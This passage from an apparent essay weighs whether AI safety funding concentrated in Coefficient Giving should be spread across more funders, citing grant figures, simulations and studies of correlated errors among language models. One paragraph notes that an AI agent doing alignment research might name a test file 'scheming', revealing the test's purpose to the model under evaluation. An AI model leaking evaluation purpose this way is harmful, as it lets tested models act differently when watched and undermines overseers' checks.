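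Funders often support the same organizations too. The research group FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the main contributors. The three may have independently recognized good work, or each may have been reassured by the others' support. The list of donors doesn't show which. Funders could find out by scoring some of the same proposals before discussing them.

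Grants funded by the same donor aren't always chosen by the same people. Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's 2026 main round, but SFF's advisers recommended the grants. Counting this money by donor makes the field look more concentrated than counting it by who evaluated the proposals. Counting by donor has the opposite effect when a new donor follows Coefficient's advice, because the field gains money but no new evaluator.

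Applicants also have many more places to apply for small grants than for large ones. About 40 people, each with a budget of $400,000 to $500,000, can approve quick grants for SFF. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000. A researcher who needs $50,000 can therefore ask dozens of people who decide separately. An organization that needs $20 million a year has few alternatives to Coefficient, since a grant that size would use almost a third of SFF's 2026 main round.

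### Projects that might do harm

A second large funder would also give harmful projects a second chance at funding, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. It is hard to say how common such projects are in AI safety, partly because people disagree about which projects are harmful. In 2026 SFF consulted a panel of nine outside organizations on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose possible benefits and harms were in dispute. It recommended 115 grants in its main round that year, so disputed proposals were not rare, though a disputed project isn't necessarily harmful.

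The panel cannot veto a grant. Its members can only give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, so SFF's advisers have to judge the evidence. When members give opinions without reasons, the advisers can easily count the same evidence twice.

A dominant funder can also make the harmful choice itself. In an online discussion of Coefficient's hiring, one commenter argued that its grant to OpenAI looks terrible in hindsight. Whether the grant did harm depends on what OpenAI would have done without it, which nobody can observe. But the example shows why a field with one funder still needs outside criticism.

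### How far ahead a funder can see

Coefficient can look further from existing work than the funder in Avin's simulation, because it doesn't have to wait for applications. Its staff identify a gap, look for someone to fill it and help that person start an organization. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a research training program. The first cohort had five fellows, and the program now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100. Coefficient chose this example itself, so we can't infer from it how often such grants fail.

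This kind of search still depends on what the staff consider a gap. It also takes much more time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals to free up time for it. People with ideas the staff had not considered then had one fewer way to reach them.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) admits that Coefficient made an important mistake by acting slowly when advances in AI made technical safety research more productive. Coefficient later had to catch up, but the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting some of that research. This is a single case, but it fits the models, in which a second funder can cover for the first's mistake.

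### AI models that make the same mistakes

AI agents now do part of the research, which creates a source of shared error that doesn't depend on who funds the work. Teams with different funders may use the same AI model, and even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions, using 14,042 questions in total. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore be wrong less often but provide less of a check on one another.

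Forecasts show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for correlated judges, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1. Adding more models with the same error correlation could not raise the total above 1.3.

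A majority vote doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but wrong answers won the vote too often. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from two companies also gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, though this involved only 12 questions and could be due to chance. Some shared errors may also come from badly written questions.

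Kim and colleagues also tested a situation much like that of an applicant trying several funders. They had 20 models rate résumés for jobs, and simulated companies that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 companies had chosen independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each company used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom every company should have rejected. Still, funders that screened proposals with different AI models would probably give applicants fewer independent chances than there are funders.

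These studies measured test answers, forecasts and résumé ratings, so they don't show how strongly errors in alignment research are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues expected the correlation to be higher when AI agents do the work, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model. They also expected the agents to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

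A second model that reviews AI-written research may miss the first model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself. A funder that wants an independent check should therefore ask which model did the work, and pay for a test that depends on different assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues compared the future role of human researchers to that of a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants. If the comparison holds, researchers, like funders, will need to work out how many of the judgments they receive are independent.

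### Creativity in research on existential risk

Currie argued in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* that ordinary scientific institutions are badly suited to studying threats to humanity's survival. Currie distinguished "cold" searches, which methodically examine ideas close to familiar ones, from "hot" searches, which jump to distant ideas. Existential risks call for hot searches because many have no precedent, involve complex systems that affect one another, and may come from sources nobody has thought of. But scientists depend on their peers' approval for jobs, publications and grants, so they have good reason to stay close to familiar work.

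Currie listed centralized funding among the causes because it tends to favor large, safe projects. The argument is informal, mostly concerns academic science, and only partly fits Coefficient. Coefficient increasingly favors large projects, and made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026. But 12 days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it also approved $10 million to help him set up an institute, which few academic funders would do.

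Adding funders wouldn't remove every reason researchers avoid risk. Gross and Bergstrom (2024) used an economic model of contracts to explain why researchers avoid risk when a funder can't see how hard they work or how risky their projects are. Rewarding results encourages effort, but it also encourages researchers to choose projects that are likely to produce results. Several funders that all reward results would have the same problem.

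Currie's most useful point for funders is that a community can be creative even if its members are cautious, as long as they start in different places. Five careful funders with different priorities could support a wider range of research than one bold funder.

### The case for a second large funder

Lewars, who advises large donors and runs a global health fund, argued in July 2026 that two funders of Coefficient's size would be better than one twice as large. The first reason is that organizations can depend so much on one funder that a single program officer's decision determines whether they survive. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. A funder in that position influences which ideas people propose as well as which ones get money.

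Lewars therefore proposed testing for concentration by asking whether another funder could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one withdrew, rather than by counting funders. For many of Coefficient's grantees, no other funder could. A single large funder also struggles to serve projects of every size, since a $100,000 project and a $100 million one need different kinds of investigation and different deadlines.

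Lewars conceded that a new foundation could have several drawbacks. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so it might just hire them away from existing foundations. If it hired people with the same views, it would add little independent judgment. Its grants would probably be worse at first, and it might duplicate an existing funder's grants or investigations. Lewars also accepted that the unilateralist's curse was a risk, but thought a few large funders could manage it by comparing notes. Lewars acknowledged a financial interest as well, because an adviser to donors benefits when donors look for alternatives.

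Coefficient agrees that the field needs more funders. In its 2025 appeal, it described its share of funding as concentrated and said that other funders could correct its blind spots. Some good projects fall outside what Good Ventures will support, including the work of some conservative policy groups. Policy organizations also benefit from donors who suit their audience. For example, a European group gains credibility from European money. Many grantees want only a minority of their income to come from Good Ventures, so a dollar from another donor can allow them to accept an additional dollar from Good Ventures.

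For these reasons, Coefficient estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants.

### The case for one experienced team

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser 2026) makes the best available case for concentrated expertise, although it was written to recruit staff rather than to oppose new funders. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads an AI grantmaking team at Coefficient, argues that the field lacks people who can find and investigate projects more than it lacks money. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and much of that funding would otherwise be delayed.

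Coefficient's staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and have seen how they turned out. Grantees also tell a major funder things they wouldn't publish. This information accumulates in one organization, where a new grantmaker can learn from colleagues who remember earlier failures. If the same staff were split among five foundations, each foundation would have less of this information.

A large team can also do work that small funders lack the resources to do. Muehlhauser contrasted funders who respond to applications with those who work out what the field is missing and recruit a founder to provide it. Finding and filling these gaps takes far more time and knowledge of the field. A single team can support rivals, too. A leading plan for alignment is to hand more of the research to AI agents. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, coauthored the paper by Bowkis and colleagues that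 criticizes this plan.

A commenter who has evaluated grants for SFF disputed that grantmaking needs so much expertise. SFF's temporary advisers investigate for a month or two and then recommend millions of dollars in grants. If they choose well, the commenter argued, Coefficient should be able to spend its money faster, and if they choose badly, SFF should stop. Muehlhauser replied that a good organization may lack money because it wants other donors, because it has just expanded its plans or because nobody has had time to review it. Muehlhauser also had specific negative information about some of SFF's grantees and doubted that better-informed grantmakers would have funded them.

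If that information is reliable, it is an argument for experience, and also for Coefficient sharing what it knows with SFF, as another commenter suggested. Commenters also pointed out that the recent graduates Muehlhauser gave as examples of successful hires had all attended Harvard or Oxford. Recruiting from so few universities may make a team more skilled without adding much variety.

The earlier model of correlated projects shows how large an advantage experience would have to provide if only the best result counted. Coefficient made 232 grants in 2025. If the results of that many grants had a correlation of 0.5 under one funder and 0.3 under several independent funders, the single funder's projects would need to be 0.36 standard deviations better on average for its expected best result to match theirs. Ten years of experience could provide that advantage if grantmakers learn which projects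 succeeded. They can see whether an organization grew, published and trained people, but not yet whether its work will make a much more powerful AI system safe.

### Whether colleagues keep thinking separately

Lewars and Muehlhauser mainly disagree about what happens when good grantmakers work together. Suppose two equally able teams each score the same 100 proposals, 20 of them good, and the field can afford 20 grants. Each team's scores separate good proposals from bad as well as the funders' did in the earlier example, and the teams' mistakes are independent unless they come to share one judgment.

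| How the two teams work | Good projects among the 20 grants |
|---|---|
| One organization averages the teams' separate scores | 12.1 |
| Two organizations each fund the proposals they rate highest | 10.8 |
| One organization's teams come to share a single judgment | 9.7 |

A single organization does best if its two teams form their opinions separately, because it can then use both scores for every proposal. It does worst if the teams influence each other so much that the second adds nothing. Lewars expects the opinions of people in one office to converge, and thinks the same people would judge more independently in separate organizations. Muehlhauser's argument depends on colleagues adding to each other's knowledge.

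Coefficient's process doesn't match the first row. Its AI teams mostly cover different subjects, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. That makes decisions faster, but the second person judges the grant after a colleague has argued for it. Coefficient could get closer to the first row by asking two officers to score its largest or most unusual proposals before discussing them. That would improve its choices without a second funder, but applicants it turned down would still have no other funder to approach.
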